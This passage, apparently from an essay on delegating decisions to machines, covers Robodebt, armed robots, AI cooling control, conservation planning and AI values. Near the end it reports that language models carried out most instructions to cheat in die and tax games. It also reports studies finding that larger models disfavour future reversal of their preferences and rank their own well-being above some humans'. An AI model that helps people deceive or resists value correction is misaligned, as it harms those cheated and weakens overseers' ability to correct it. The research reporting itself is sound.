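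The tax office knew what people had earned in a year, but benefits depended on what they had earned in each fortnight. The program estimated fortnightly earnings by dividing the year's income by 26. The social policy scholar Peter Whiteford, who analysed the scheme for a royal commission, points out in The Conversation that this treats people as if they had steady earnings all year. Many people on benefits have uneven earnings, and students in particular often work for only part of the tax year.

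A simplified benefit of $500 a fortnight illustrates what averaging does. Recipients can earn $150 a fortnight with no reduction, then lose 50 cents of benefit for each dollar above that. A student has no job for the first 13 fortnights of the tax year, reports this truthfully and receives $6,500, exactly what the rules allow. She then earns $1,500 in each of the remaining 13 fortnights and claims no benefit.

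Her tax return shows income of $19,500, an average of $750 a fortnight. At that income, the benefit would be $500 minus half of $600, or $200. The program therefore calculates that she received $300 too much in each of the 13 fortnights when she had no job, and it bills her for $3,900.

A man who earned $750 every fortnight and hid it to claim the full benefit would have the same tax return, but he really would owe the money. No computer, however powerful, could use their yearly totals to tell these two people apart, but a few payslips would show the difference.

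Before the scheme, officials looked into about 20,000 mismatches of this kind a year and could ask an employer for the missing details. At its peak, the automated system started about 20,000 reviews a week. People had to find the evidence themselves, sometimes for jobs they had left years before, and if they did not reply, the debt could stand. This resembles the veto grade of delegation, except that the person who had to stop the decision might never have seen the letter because they had moved house.

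Under the Robodebt scheme, the Australian government wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people, according to The New Daily (2023). *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* records that critics had publicly attacked the scheme by the end of 2016, but that the government continued it until November 2019. In 2020, the government settled a class action and reduced every debt based on averaging to zero. The commissioner, Catherine Holmes, called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", as quoted in Albanese's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*.

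People were largely at fault, not the machine, as a defender of machine control can argue. The program did the arithmetic correctly, and Holmes accused officials of dishonesty and collusion in hiding that the scheme was illegal. A better-designed system with access to payslips might have found real overpayments and spared the student. But people will always choose a machine's method and decide whether to listen to complaints, and automation let the people behind this scheme do much more damage than they could have done by hand.

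The department's mistake was failing to test averaging, not choosing a simple method. Some of the formulas that beat Grove's experts were just as simple, but researchers had checked their predictions against what happened to real patients. If the department had tried averaging on a few hundred people whose payslips it already had, it would have found, before sending any letters, that the method produced false debts.

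### Soldiers without fear or anger

The American roboticist Ronald Arkin thinks automation could prevent some of the worst harm that people do to each other. In "The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems" (2010), he argues that armed robots could one day obey the laws of war better than human soldiers do, though he does not expect them to be perfect.

He cites a US Army survey of troops in Iraq in 2006, in which only 47 per cent of soldiers and 38 per cent of marines agreed that they should treat civilians with dignity and respect. About one in ten said they had mistreated civilians. Only 55 per cent of the soldiers and 40 per cent of the marines said they would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent person.

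Arkin blames much of this on fear, anger and the desire for revenge, which robots would not have. A soldier who sees a man reach into his coat may shoot because he could be killed if he waits. A robot could wait to see whether the man had a gun or a telephone, since its army can replace it. It could also have better sensors than a soldier and report crimes that a soldier's comrades would keep quiet about.

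Arkin proposed a program called an ethical governor, which would check a robot's decision to fire before the weapon fired. The governor would block the shot if any rule forbade it, for example because the target was in a hospital. Otherwise, the robot would still need an order that required the attack, and the governor would then compare the likely harm to civilians with the target's military value. Arkin tested the program in computer simulations that gave it the identity of each target in advance.

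The computer scientist Noel Sharkey objects that a robot may be able to recognise a rifle, but not whether the man holding it is an insurgent or a shepherd guarding his sheep. The law defines civilians mainly as people who are not combatants, which is little help in telling them apart. Judging whether an attack would do excessive harm to civilians is harder still, because there is no agreed way to weigh their lives against the value of a military target such as a bridge. Arkin accepts that robots cannot yet make these judgements, and has supported a moratorium on using them until they can.

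Robert Sparrow asks whom a court should punish if a robot commits a war crime. The programmer may not have foreseen the crime, the commander may not have been able to prevent it, and punishing the robot would be pointless. Arkin would require someone to accept responsibility before each mission. That would give the court someone to hold responsible, but a commander who accepted would be answering for a decision he did not make.

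Robots lack pity as well as anger. In 1968, while American soldiers were massacring villagers at My Lai in Vietnam, the helicopter pilot Hugh Thompson landed between the soldiers and some of the survivors and got the survivors out. A robot with a working governor could refuse orders to kill civilians without feeling pity, but the army that gave the orders might also control the governor. Arkin's proposal could therefore prevent crimes of panic and revenge while leaving a government free to commit planned ones, like the massacre in El Fasher.

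Robots could reduce civilian deaths in each war and still increase the total, because governments might go to war more often if fewer of their own soldiers died. For example, if robots halved the civilian deaths in each war but governments fought three times as many wars, total civilian deaths would rise by half. Nobody knows whether governments would go to war more often.

No army has published figures comparable to Waymo's, so the evidence consists of incidents, some of which favor machine decisions and some human ones. In 1988, the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. The ship's computer system had correctly recorded that the plane was climbing, but crew members who expected an attack reported that it was diving. Arkin cites this as an example of people forcing facts to fit what they already believe.

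In 2003, during the Iraq war, American Patriot missile batteries misidentified a British and an American plane as missiles and shot them down, killing three airmen. An official American review later found that the Patriot was largely automatic and that its crews had learned to trust its software. Unlike the crew of the *Vincennes*, who should have believed their computer, the Patriot crews should have doubted theirs. In both cases, the crews had minutes at most to work out whether the computer was right.

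An army can also delegate the decision to kill while a person formally remains in charge. In 2024, the Israeli magazine *+972* reported, based on interviews with six intelligence officers, that Israel's army had used a program called Lavender to mark up to 37,000 people in Gaza as suspected militants. The officers said they sometimes spent about 20 seconds approving each target, although they knew that the program was wrong in about 10 per cent of cases. The army denied using artificial intelligence to identify militants and said that its analysts check each target. If the officers' account is right, up to 3,700 of the people marked were not militants, and 20 seconds was too little time to identify them.

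### Decisions that people can check

Waymo's cars have the strongest record of reducing harm, and their mistakes were also the easiest to find. Everyone agrees that an injury is bad, it usually happens within seconds of the wrong decision, and the company must report it to a regulator that can order a recall. Mistakes by the formulas in Grove's review were similarly easy to find, though researchers might wait months to learn whether a patient had relapsed.

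Bail meets these conditions only in part. A court learns within months whether a released defendant came back to court, but it never learns which jailed defendants would have. If it trained a new program only on the defendants it released, it could keep jailing the same kinds of harmless people for decades, and its records would not show the mistake.

Robodebt's victims could see the mistake as soon as they opened the letter, but they could not correct it. The government had already announced how many billions it expected to save, so each false debt looked like progress toward that total. Seeing an error is of little use unless the people who see it can stop it or make someone else stop it.

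Most of the decisions that Fuller wanted to give to computers would be much harder to check than those of a self-driving car. Suppose a machine handled one international crisis a year and let 1 in 100 end in war, while human leaders would have let 2 in 100 do so. The machine would be twice as safe, but the chance of 50 years without a war would be 61 per cent with the machine and 36 per cent with the leaders. Fifty years of peace would therefore be weak evidence that the machine was better. Waymo's cars drive millions of miles a week, a distance over which human drivers would have had several injury crashes, so its engineers can learn more about the cars' safety in a week than anyone could learn about the crisis machine's in 50 years.

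## Whether automated control has reduced harm to the environment

People can check the results of automated control sooner in a cooling system than in a self-driving taxi, because a meter records how much electricity the system uses. Cooling buildings takes about 10 per cent of the world's electricity, and much of that electricity still comes from coal and gas. Machine-learning programs have run the cooling in real buildings, whereas much of the evidence on conservation comes from simulations.

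### Cooling a building

Many large buildings get their cooling from a chiller plant, which chills water and pumps it around the building. Engineers normally write fixed rules for running the plant. Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, describe a program that replaced such rules. Every five minutes, it went through four steps:

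1. It read 50 measurements, such as temperatures, water flow and which machines were on.
2. It listed about 100,000 combinations of 12 settings, leaving out any that broke the plant's fixed limits.
3. For each combination, a group of neural networks (programs that learn patterns from examples) predicted how much energy the plant would use and whether anything, such as the water temperature, would go out of bounds.
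4. It discarded the combinations that seemed likely to break a limit, and usually chose the one with the lowest predicted energy use.

The program penalized combinations that the networks disagreed about. It occasionally tried a less certain one to learn from it, and each night's retraining included that day's results. It learned, for example, to have the cooling towers produce colder water than the old rules did. The towers then used more electricity, but the chillers used less, and the plant as a whole saved energy.

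Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, had tried the idea on Google's own data centres, the buildings that house its computers. Evans and Gao (2016), in *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%*, reported that a program's recommendations cut the energy used for cooling by 40 per cent. The saving is a much smaller share of a building's total electricity, because cooling uses only a small part of it. Suppose the computers use 100 units and everything else, the overhead, uses 12, of which cooling takes 4.5. Cutting the cooling by 40 per cent saves 1.8 units, which is 15 per cent of the overhead, as Evans and Gao also reported, but under 2 per cent of the total.

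In 2018, the program began controlling the cooling directly instead of only recommending changes. According to DeepMind's *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, the operators had found that its recommendations took too much effort to carry out. They could still switch it off at any time and return the plant to its old rules. After some months, it was saving about 30 per cent on average, although DeepMind had confined it to a narrow range of settings for safety. Both figures are the company's own, and the only evidence in the 2016 announcement is a graph of one typical day.

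The trials by Luo and colleagues are more convincing. They worked at DeepMind, Google and the equipment maker Trane, and tested their program at a university and at a complex with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. For three months at each site, the program and Trane's rules controlled the cooling plant on alternate days. The researchers ignored the first two hours after each handover and compared only hours with similar weather and cooling demand. Under the program, the plant used about 9 per cent less energy at the university and 13 per cent less at the complex, and kept within the comfort limits about as often as it did under the rules.

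Trane had tuned its rules before the trials, so the program might save more in an ordinary building. It might save less in a hot city, because its advantage shrank in hot weather, when the machines were running near full capacity and left it few choices. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the work as two field experiments rather than a broad, lasting rollout. If every cooling system in the world saved as much, the total would be about 1 per cent of the world's electricity, but most systems are much simpler than a chiller plant.

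Even in these buildings, people had trouble telling a machine what they wanted. The managers could look at the plant and say whether something was wrong, but they could not list every limit in advance. The team ended up with 59 limits on the settings and 24 on the results, and some sets of limits left the program with no permitted action. The reward counted only energy, so in a dry city somebody would have to remember to limit the water that cooling towers evaporate.

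### Which land to protect

A conservation agency may have to wait decades to learn whether it protected the right forest. To avoid that wait, Silvestro, Goria and colleagues (2022), in *Improving biodiversity protection through artificial intelligence*, trained a program called CAPTAIN on simulated landscapes. Each landscape is a grid with its own species, which disturbances such as logging gradually kill off while the climate changes. The program picks areas to protect within a fixed budget and receives a reward for the species that survive. It learns by trial and reward, a method called reinforcement learning. The researchers make small random changes to the program and shift it towards the changes that earn more reward.

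In 250 simulations, CAPTAIN protected on average 26 per cent more species than random choice when it had a full survey of the wildlife at every step. With rough records of the kind that volunteers collect, it still protected 24.9 per cent more. With only one perfect survey, at the start, the figure fell to 20 per cent. An agency might therefore do better to send volunteers out every year than to pay for one expensive survey.

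When the researchers instead rewarded CAPTAIN for the amount of land protected, it chose the cheapest land. It protected 27.6 per cent more land than random choice did, but 13.6 per cent more species died out. Governments make the same mistake and have long set international conservation targets by area. Researchers can at least use a simulation to find a poor measure of success before anyone buys the land.

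The researchers also compared CAPTAIN with Marxan, the most widely used planning program. When both had to spend the whole budget at once, CAPTAIN did better in 64 per cent of the simulations and lost 9.2 per cent fewer species on average. When both could protect one area at a time, it did better in 77.2 per cent and lost 18.5 per cent fewer. The researchers then used maps of 1,517 tree species that grow only in Madagascar, and set each program a target of protecting at least 10 per cent of every species' range. CAPTAIN met the target in 68 per cent of its attempts, and Marxan in at most 2 per cent. This test used real maps but only simulated the protection.

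CAPTAIN could also have been tested against stronger methods than Marxan, which gives approximate answers. In *Exact integer linear programming solvers outperform simulated annealing*, Schuster, Hanson and colleagues (2020) found that in a Canadian case, exact mathematical methods, which involve no learning, produced plans 12 to 30 per cent cheaper than Marxan's. CAPTAIN may be more useful for planning over many years, because Marxan and similar programs are designed to make a single plan.

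A newer version chooses land to restore. In *Using Artificial Intelligence to Optimize Ecological Restoration for Climate and Biodiversity* (2026), Silvestro, Goria and colleagues found in simulations that giving threatened species even a modest weight helped them a great deal and reduced the carbon captured only slightly. They also tried it on plant data from South America's Atlantic Forest. Their reward gives a critically endangered species 64 times the weight of a species at little risk. Somebody chose that number, as with the weights at the reservoir, but anyone can read it and object, which the designers of the wildness creator could not offer.

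### Robots and divers on the reef

COTSBot hunts crown-of-thorns starfish in the sea and kills them by injection. Its makers at Queensland University of Technology (QUT) gave it more freedom in stages. In early trials, it sent them video and they approved each injection, according to Cosmos' *Robot delivers lethal injection to crown of thorns starfish*. Once it had done well, they let it inject starfish on its own while they watched.

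QUT's *Eliminating invasive reef species* reports that the robot detects starfish with 99.4 per cent accuracy. But its camera can recognise only visible starfish, and many hide in the coral. *Detectability of Crown-of-Thorns Starfish and Consequences for Culling or Removal* (Pratchett and Caballes, 2025) found that at least 20 per cent escape notice even when people search a small area intensively. A robot no better than those people at finding hidden starfish would also miss at least 20 per cent, however accurately it recognised the visible ones.

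COTSBot was also too big and expensive for wide use, and only an expert could deploy it, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Sea-Star Murdering Robots Are Deployed in Great Barrier Reef*. Semana's *Crearon un robot para destruir una plaga marina* reports that the team built a smaller successor, RangerBot, and soon adapted it to spread coral larvae. *A Cooperative Dynamic Task Assignment Framework for COTSBot AUVs* (2021) presents a plan for several COTSBots to divide up the work. The plan did well in simulations, and its designers left sea trials for later. According to QUT's own description of the project, human divers do the culling.

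The divers' culling has had good results. *Protecting Great Barrier Reef resilience through effective management of crown-of-thorns starfish outbreaks* (Matthews, Williamson and colleagues, 2024) compares the latest wave of starfish with the previous one, when divers protected only a few tourist sites. Near Townsville, where culling began in time and on a large enough scale, coral cover rose by 44 per cent, after falling by 37 per cent in the earlier wave. Areas with little or no culling continued to lose coral. Several of the researchers work for the authority that runs the programme, and nobody assigned the culling at random, but the surveys cover hundreds of reefs over 36 years.

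Computers predicted where starfish larvae would drift, which helped managers choose which reefs the divers should visit. Computers can also compare strategies that nobody could test in the sea. In the simulations in *Optimising crown-of-thorns starfish control effort on the Great Barrier Reef*, killing most of the starfish in a small area saved more coral than killing a few everywhere. The gain was modest, at 72 to 175 square kilometres of coral after a century.

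### A machine in charge of the common pool

The skippers in the fishery would overfish even with perfect information, so they need a different kind of help than the divers do. In *Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour* (2024), Koster, Pîslar and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google DeepMind, tested whether a machine could get people to look after a common-pool resource by deciding how to share it out.

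Four players share a pool of 200 units. In each round, a manager gives some of the pool to each player, who decides how much to keep and how much to return. Whatever the players return grows by 40 per cent, but the pool holds at most 200 units, and if it reaches zero it cannot recover. The players earn money for what they keep. They do not know how many rounds there will be, and they cannot talk, vote or punish one another.

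Suppose the manager divides the whole pool equally among the four players, giving each 50 units. If everyone keeps 14 and returns 36, the 144 units they return grow to just over 200, so they can repeat this indefinitely. If one player keeps all 50 and the other three still return 36 each, the 108 units returned grow to about 151. The selfish player is 36 units ahead of the others, but in the next round all four get about 38.

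The researchers first tried three simple managers, each with 40 groups of people for 40 rounds. The first shared the pool equally among the players. The pool usually collapsed, and all four players were still taking part at the end in only 5 per cent of games. The second shared the pool in proportion to what each player had returned in the last round, so a player who returned nothing got nothing and could never return anything again. The pool lasted in 60 per cent of these games, but never with all four players. The third used an equal mixture of the two methods and kept all four players in the game to the end 30 per cent of the time.

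The researchers built artificial players that imitated people from earlier games, and used them to train a better manager, a program rewarded for the players' total earnings. The program then managed 40 groups of real people. Its players earned about 150 per cent more than players under the proportional manager, the best of the simple ones, and shared the gains more equally. The pool lasted in 65 per cent of its games, and in more than half of those all four players were still taking part.

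The program learned to be strict when the pool was low and generous when it was full. When a player returned nothing, it usually cut that player off for one to five rounds, then made a generous offer to bring the player back. Nobody had instructed it to promote equality, but a player with nothing cannot help refill the pool.

The researchers then wrote a simple rule that did much the same as the program. When the pool holds *R* units, the rule divides a fraction of it, (*R*/200)^22, equally among the players and the rest in proportion to what each player last returned. It divides only about 10 per cent of a 180-unit pool equally, but all of a 200-unit pool. In a second experiment, the rule earned the players about as much as the program did and divided the money more equally. A retrained program later earned them somewhat more than the rule but divided the money less equally. Players still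 preferred the rule, which they found fairer and easier to understand. They had received an explanation of how the rule worked, but nobody could have explained to them how the program worked.

A machine found a good rule for sharing a common pool, and people could then apply the rule without the machine. A skipper who lost part of his quota under the rule could check the calculation himself, which would answer Danaher's worry about decisions that nobody can contest. Koster and his colleagues similarly say machine learning could help by informing policymakers rather than replacing them.

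The experiment left out the main human alternative, which is for communities to manage shared resources themselves. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom spent her career studying communities that did this with forests and fisheries, and other experiments have found that players cooperate more when they can talk or exclude freeloaders. The manager could also stop a player from taking anything by allocating them nothing. Few fisheries ministries have that power, because a skipper who has lost his quota can still take his boat out and fish.

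### What the machines use

AI also harms the environment because its computers need electricity. In April 2025, the International Energy Agency, which advises governments, estimated that data centres had used about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, or 1.5 per cent of the world's electricity. It expected their use to reach about 945 terawatt-hours by 2030. AI accounted for a minority of the 2024 figure but much of the expected growth. Generating the electricity for all data centres released about 180 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, and the agency's central projection for 2035 was about 300 million.

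The IEA also estimated that if industry, transport and buildings widely adopted existing uses of AI, emissions in 2035 would be about 1.4 billion tonnes lower, a saving more than four times what the data centres would emit. But the agency saw no momentum towards adoption on that scale. About a fifth of the saving would only cancel out the data centres' emissions.

In 2025, the economist Nicholas Stern and his colleagues gave a larger estimate, that AI could cut emissions by between 3.2 and 5.4 billion tonnes a year by 2035 in electricity, meat and dairy, and cars alone, while adding between 0.4 and 1.6 billion tonnes of its own. Much of this saving depends on how quickly people change what they buy. AI may help a company develop a plant-based burger that tastes like beef, but emissions fall only when people eat it instead of beef. Stern and his colleagues do not expect markets to bring this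 about by themselves, and want governments to take an active part.

AI's electricity use is therefore more certain than its savings. An electricity company can read a data centre's meter, but measuring a saving requires working out what would have happened without AI. Luo's team could do this by switching their program off every other day, but nobody can run that test on the world's diet.

### When efficiency increases demand

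Savings can also shrink because people use more of whatever becomes cheaper, which economists call the rebound effect. When the rebound wipes out the whole saving, they call it Jevons' paradox, after William Stanley Jevons, who observed in 1865 that Britain burned more coal as its steam engines became more efficient.

Suppose a new chip halves the electricity that a language model needs to answer a question. If people ask as many questions as before, electricity use falls by half. If they ask 50 per cent more, it falls by a quarter, and if they ask three times as many, it rises by half.

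According to *Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI* (2025), a direct rebound occurs only if something becomes more efficient and demand for it is elastic, meaning that people buy a good deal more when the price falls. If energy per answer and price both fall by a factor of *k*, and demand has an elasticity of *e*, the number of answers rises by a factor of *k*^*e* and total energy use changes by a factor of *k*^(*e*−1). Energy use therefore falls if *e* is below 1 and rises if it is above 1.

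According to *The environmental impact of ICT* (2026), Google says it reduced the energy for a typical text prompt to its Gemini assistant by a factor of 33 in one year. This would cut the total energy for prompts by 83 per cent if the elasticity of demand were 0.5, but double it if the elasticity were 1.2. Nobody knows the true elasticity, and demand does not depend only on price, since many people use these assistants for free and use them more as they improve. Google has also said that building AI into more of its products may make its emissions harder to reduce because of the energy required.

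*Expert Assessment* (2025) distinguishes this direct rebound from an indirect one, in which people spend what they have saved on something else that uses resources. It draws on work by the AI researchers Sasha Luccioni and Emma Strubell and the scholar Kate Crawford, who argued in 2025 that efficiency alone will not make AI sustainable, because competition gives companies a strong reason to use savings to grow. The paper's further conclusion, that the overall result is more harm, is too sweeping. A shopping centre will not overcool its customers because cooling has become cheaper, so most of the 13 per cent saving probably lasts. In a data centre, however, cheaper cooling makes computing cheaper, so the owner may well build another data centre.

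Some uses of AI increase emissions even though they save energy. *Tackling "AI against sustainability"* (2026) points out that digital tools make it cheaper to extract oil and gas, which can raise demand and slow the move away from them. In an invented example, each barrel from an oilfield causes 10 units of emissions when the company pumps it and 90 when somebody burns it. A learning program cuts the first figure to 9 and makes pumping cheaper, as the company wanted, so the company produces 105 barrels instead of 100. Total emissions rise from 10,000 units to 10,395, unless the extra barrels replace some that another company would have produced.

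A binding limit on emissions would deal with most of this. If a country allowed only a fixed amount each year, cheaper oil or computing could not push its emissions above that amount, and efficient machines would make the limit easier to meet. The limit would work like the total catch limit for the fishery, but a government would have to set and enforce it.

### Willingness to act

Whether machines could greatly reduce environmental harm depends on what has stopped people from doing so. In the buildings, the obstacle was poor decisions. Nobody wanted to waste electricity, but the engineers' rules were not as good as a program that could compare 100,000 options every five minutes. When people agree on the goal and already have the power to act, better decisions help about as much as the trials suggest.

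Better methods and more money both mattered on the reef. In 2002, divers were injecting starfish but had the resources to protect only certain tourist sites. By 2018, researchers had found a way to kill a starfish with one injection instead of several, and had improved the choice of reefs. The government had also paid to expand the programme from one or two vessels to between five and seven, and without enough boats, even a perfect choice of reefs would have been little use.

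The shortage is far larger for conservation as a whole. The world would need to spend over $600 billion more each year to meet the goals that 196 countries have adopted, according to an estimate that Silvestro and colleagues cite in their 2026 paper. The Global Environment Facility, a major public fund, provides about $1.3 billion. CAPTAIN could help it spend that money better, but choosing land better would not make up the difference.

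Governments have known for decades that they could limit climate change by taxing or capping emissions, but most have done less than their own advisers recommended. AI can help improve forecasts and make clean technology cheaper, which would make action easier. But the main obstacle to cutting emissions faster seems to be that the people who would bear the cost do not want to, or do not trust others to do the same.

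A defender of machine control can reply that this is why machines should decide and not just advise. Many governments have handed interest rates to an independent central bank because they knew they would be tempted to cut them before elections. Voters who want lower emissions but dislike every particular measure might likewise agree in advance to let somebody else set the limit. But central bankers are people, and a committee of people could set an emissions limit too. Either way, politicians would have to give up the power to change the limit whenever it hurts, and a country that won't accept a carbon tax from its own parliament has little reason to accept one from a machine.

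## What values machines would bring to the decisions

If a country handed control of its emissions limit to a machine, questions nobody had foreseen would soon come up, such as how to weigh a closed steelworks against a flooded village. The answers would depend on the machine's values, meaning the preferences that govern its choices, whether or not it feels anything. The case for delegation assumes that greater intelligence brings better values, that a machine without greed or fear would be responsible, that there is one good for it to serve, and that people can find out what it values before they rely on it.

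### Clever machines and good ones

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues in "The Superintelligent Will" (2012) that intelligence does not bring good values. Almost any level of intelligence, he says, can go with almost any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. He calls this the orthogonality thesis because he pictures intelligence and goals as two axes at right angles. By intelligence he means skill at predicting, planning and fitting means to ends. A better route planner, for example, finds quicker routes without becoming more selective about destinations.

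The thesis implies that a clever machine could have bad goals, not that it will.

Moral realists, who think some moral claims are true whatever anyone believes, can reply that a machine that reasons better than people should find more of these truths, just as it would find more prime numbers. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pain unless it will fall on a Tuesday, and who would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday. The man knows the facts and plans competently, yet Parfit thought him irrational. If goals themselves can be irrational, a rational enough machine might give up its irrational ones.

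But a machine could discover a moral truth without being moved to act on it. Many people agree that factory farming is wrong and still eat factory-farmed chicken. Some philosophers hold that nobody can sincerely judge an act wrong and be wholly indifferent to it. Even if they are right, a machine could work out which acts are wrong without sincerely judging them so, much as an anthropologist can learn what a religion forbids without joining it. Nor would a machine need to grasp moral truths fully to run a fishing fleet. Bostrom argues that a machine might plan superbly while lacking whatever faculty people use to grasp them.

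Dietrich's claim that machines would be better because evolution did not shape them has the same problem. Not having evolved would spare machines one source of bad goals, but it would not give them a source of good ones.

### Greed at second hand

A machine could lack greed, fear, prejudice and every other human vice without being responsible, because it might still not care about anyone or answer to anyone. The manager of a good care home doesn't steal from the residents, but she also notices when one of them stops eating, and if she fails to notice, she has to explain herself to the family and the inspectors.

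A machine could also serve its users' vices. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, tested this with a game in which 597 people privately observed ten rolls of a die and earned one US cent for every spot reported. Honest reports earned about 35 cents on average, while reporting ten sixes earned 60. Some people reported their own rolls, and the rest had a machine report for them, instructing it in one of three ways.

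| Who reported, and on what instructions | People who were honest |
|---|---|
| The person | 95% |
| A machine, with a written rule for each number | about 75% |
| A machine, trained on examples the person chose | about 50% |
| A machine, with a dial running from accuracy to profit | about 15% |

Few people will write a rule that reports a die roll of one as a six, but most will turn a dial towards profit and leave the details to the machine. A second experiment, in which 801 people could choose whether to delegate, produced much the same results.

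The researchers then had 390 people write instructions in ordinary language for human helpers and for language models. People asked for some cheating in about a quarter of the instructions, and they asked humans about as often as machines. In this experiment and a similar one about tax, human helpers carried out roughly 25 to 40 per cent of the instructions to cheat as much as possible, although they would have earned more by obeying. The four language models carried out about 95 per cent of such instructions in the die game and about 60 per cent in the tax game, where the tax went to the Red Cross.

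A fisheries minister who wants false catch figures needs clerks to produce them, and some clerks will refuse. If machines replace the clerks, the minister no longer faces that obstacle, even if the machines aren't greedy. The experiment may overstate people's willingness to refuse, because its human helpers stood to lose only a little money if they did. Officials with careers to protect helped hide that the Robodebt scheme was illegal.

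Developers can make models refuse more often. Köbis and colleagues tried adding several warnings, and an explicit ban on misreporting die rolls, placed at the end of the user's own instructions, worked best. But writing such a ban requires foreseeing the particular way of cheating. The four models tested dated from 2024 or earlier. Newer ones may behave better, although the oldest of the four responded best to the warnings.

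Responsibility for a bad decision is a separate matter. Korecki (2024), in *Biospheric AI*, considers whether the makers of an autonomous machine bear all, some or none of the responsibility for what it does. He prefers "some", partly because full responsibility might deter ethical scientists from doing research, though a court would not accept that reason from a bridge builder. He also suggests that the machine itself might become a moral agent, with its maker in the role of a parent. But as Sparrow argued about armed robots, punishing a machine is pointless, so in effect nobody would be held responsible for the machine's share of the blame.

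The dial shows how this could happen on a small scale. The person who turned it never asked for a lie, and the machine that lied had no money or reputation to lose. Köbis and colleagues point out that machines may at least leave more evidence than human helpers do. An investigator could use that evidence to find out who set the dial.

### Elephants, trees and villagers

Even a caring and accountable machine would need a way to decide whom to care about. Between 1967 and 1994, rangers in South Africa's Kruger National Park killed more than 14,000 elephants to protect the rest of the park. Elephants strip and topple the tall trees where eagles and vultures nest. Campaigners objected that elephants are intelligent and seem to grieve for their dead, and the park stopped the culls. The park now has more than twice as many elephants, and a herd that breaks through the fence can eat a farmer's crop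 in a night.

A machine built to protect the ecosystem might resume culling elephants. One built to prevent animal suffering would not, but it would have to decide whether to stop lions from killing their prey. One built for human welfare might choose the number of elephants that best balanced attracting tourists against protecting fields. All three could reach these different decisions from the same aerial count. A machine might find a compromise, such as darting some of the elephants with contraceptives, but it would still have to decide how much tree damage to accept while the drug took effect.

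Most alignment research treats what humans want as the standard for a machine's decisions. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, for example, has proposed that a machine's only objective should be to satisfy human preferences as far as possible. Elephants would count because many people care about them, but a beetle that nobody has heard of would count for nothing unless people also wanted to protect unknown species. Other writers would count every being that can feel, which would include elephants but exclude trees.

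Korecki finds both positions too narrow and argues that AI should avoid harming the biosphere, by which he means all life on Earth as one interdependent system. He tries to derive this from a premise nearly everyone accepts, that AI should not harm people. He reasons that people depend on the biosphere as an organ depends on a body, so whatever harms the biosphere harms people.

This is plausible for large-scale destruction but not for every loss. A village that clears some woodland to grow wheat may be better off for generations. Korecki does limit "harm" to damage that natural systems cannot repair, or more simply to a fall in the number of living beings they can support. But under the simpler definition, choking a lake with algae might not count as harm, because the lake may then support far more living beings than a clear one.

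He also raises the worry that such an AI might kill people because people destroy the biosphere. He answers that people are part of the biosphere, so a ban on harming it protects them too. But earlier in the paper he says that death is an integral part of the biosphere's cycles and does not in itself harm it. On that view, being part of the biosphere does not protect people, just as it did not protect Kruger's elephants. To keep people safe, he would have to add a rule against harming them and say which rule prevails when the two conflict.

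Korecki thinks people understand the biosphere too poorly for anyone to optimise it, so he does not want a machine to manage the planet. He would rather use AI to decode whale calls or to represent a forest in court. A judge would still decide the case and would have to weigh the forest's interests against the village's.

### How a language model gets its values

The reservoir's operator could write the weights for farms, town and wetland on a sheet of paper. No such sheet exists for a language model, because its values come out of training, which typically goes like this:

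1. The model learns to predict the next word in an enormous body of text, and it picks up the attitudes of the people who wrote the text along with their grammar.
2. People compare pairs of the model's answers and mark the better one, and a second program learns to predict their verdicts.
3. Developers adjust the model so that its answers score well with the second program. Some also write out a set of principles and have a model judge answers against them.

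The second and third steps are called reinforcement learning from human feedback. The people who compare answers see what a model wrote but not what produced it, so they would give the same marks to a model that will be honest in all circumstances and to one that has only learned what an honest answer looks like.

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tried to measure the values that language models acquire in training. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They then asked 23 models to choose between pairs of these events, presenting each pair in both orders.

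They used these choices to estimate how much each model valued each event. They gave each event an average score μ and a variance σ², which allows for inconsistent choices. The chance that a model prefers event 1 to event 2 is Φ((μ₁ − μ₂)/√(σ₁² + σ₂²)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the scores are 1 and 0 and each variance is 0.5, the model should pick the first event 84 per cent of the time.

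A set of scores can predict a model's choices well only if the model doesn't choose haphazardly. The scores fitted larger models better than smaller ones. The largest models preferred A to B, B to C and C to A in under 1 per cent of the cases tested. When the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option that scored highest for them more than 60 per cent of the time.

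GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, appeared to value one Japanese life as much as about ten American lives, and to rank its own well-being above that of a middle-class American. Such a model may deny preferring one country's people to another's if asked directly.

The ten-to-one figure may overstate the preference for one nationality. The researchers assumed that the value a model places on *N* lives rises with the logarithm of *N*. If the curves for two countries have the same slope *a* and differ in height by *d*, the exchange rate between them is *e*^(*d*/*a*). Halving the slope squares the rate, so 3 to 1 becomes 9 to 1. A model that hardly distinguishes between saving 100 people and saving 1,000 would be a poor choice to run an ambulance service, but its shallow slope also makes a slight preference for one nationality look like a huge one.

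The scores of different models also grew more alike as the models became more capable. Mazeika and colleagues suspect this is because developers train them on much the same text. A moral realist might hope instead that the models were converging on moral truth, but that is hard to reconcile with valuing people of one nationality ten times as much as people of another. More encouragingly, larger models tended to give lower scores to outcomes in which an AI gained power through coercion. But they also gave lower scores than smaller models did to futures in which their own strongest preferences had been reversed. This is a bad sign for anyone who plans to correct a machine's values later, though it doesn't show that the models would resist retraining.

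The researchers also retrained a model to match the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly, which reduced the model's political bias, even on questions outside the training. Developers may therefore be able to change a model's values once they have measured them, but somebody still has to decide whose values to put in. The simulated assembly was based on profiles from the American census, so it did not represent people living in other countries.

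### Asking the same question twice

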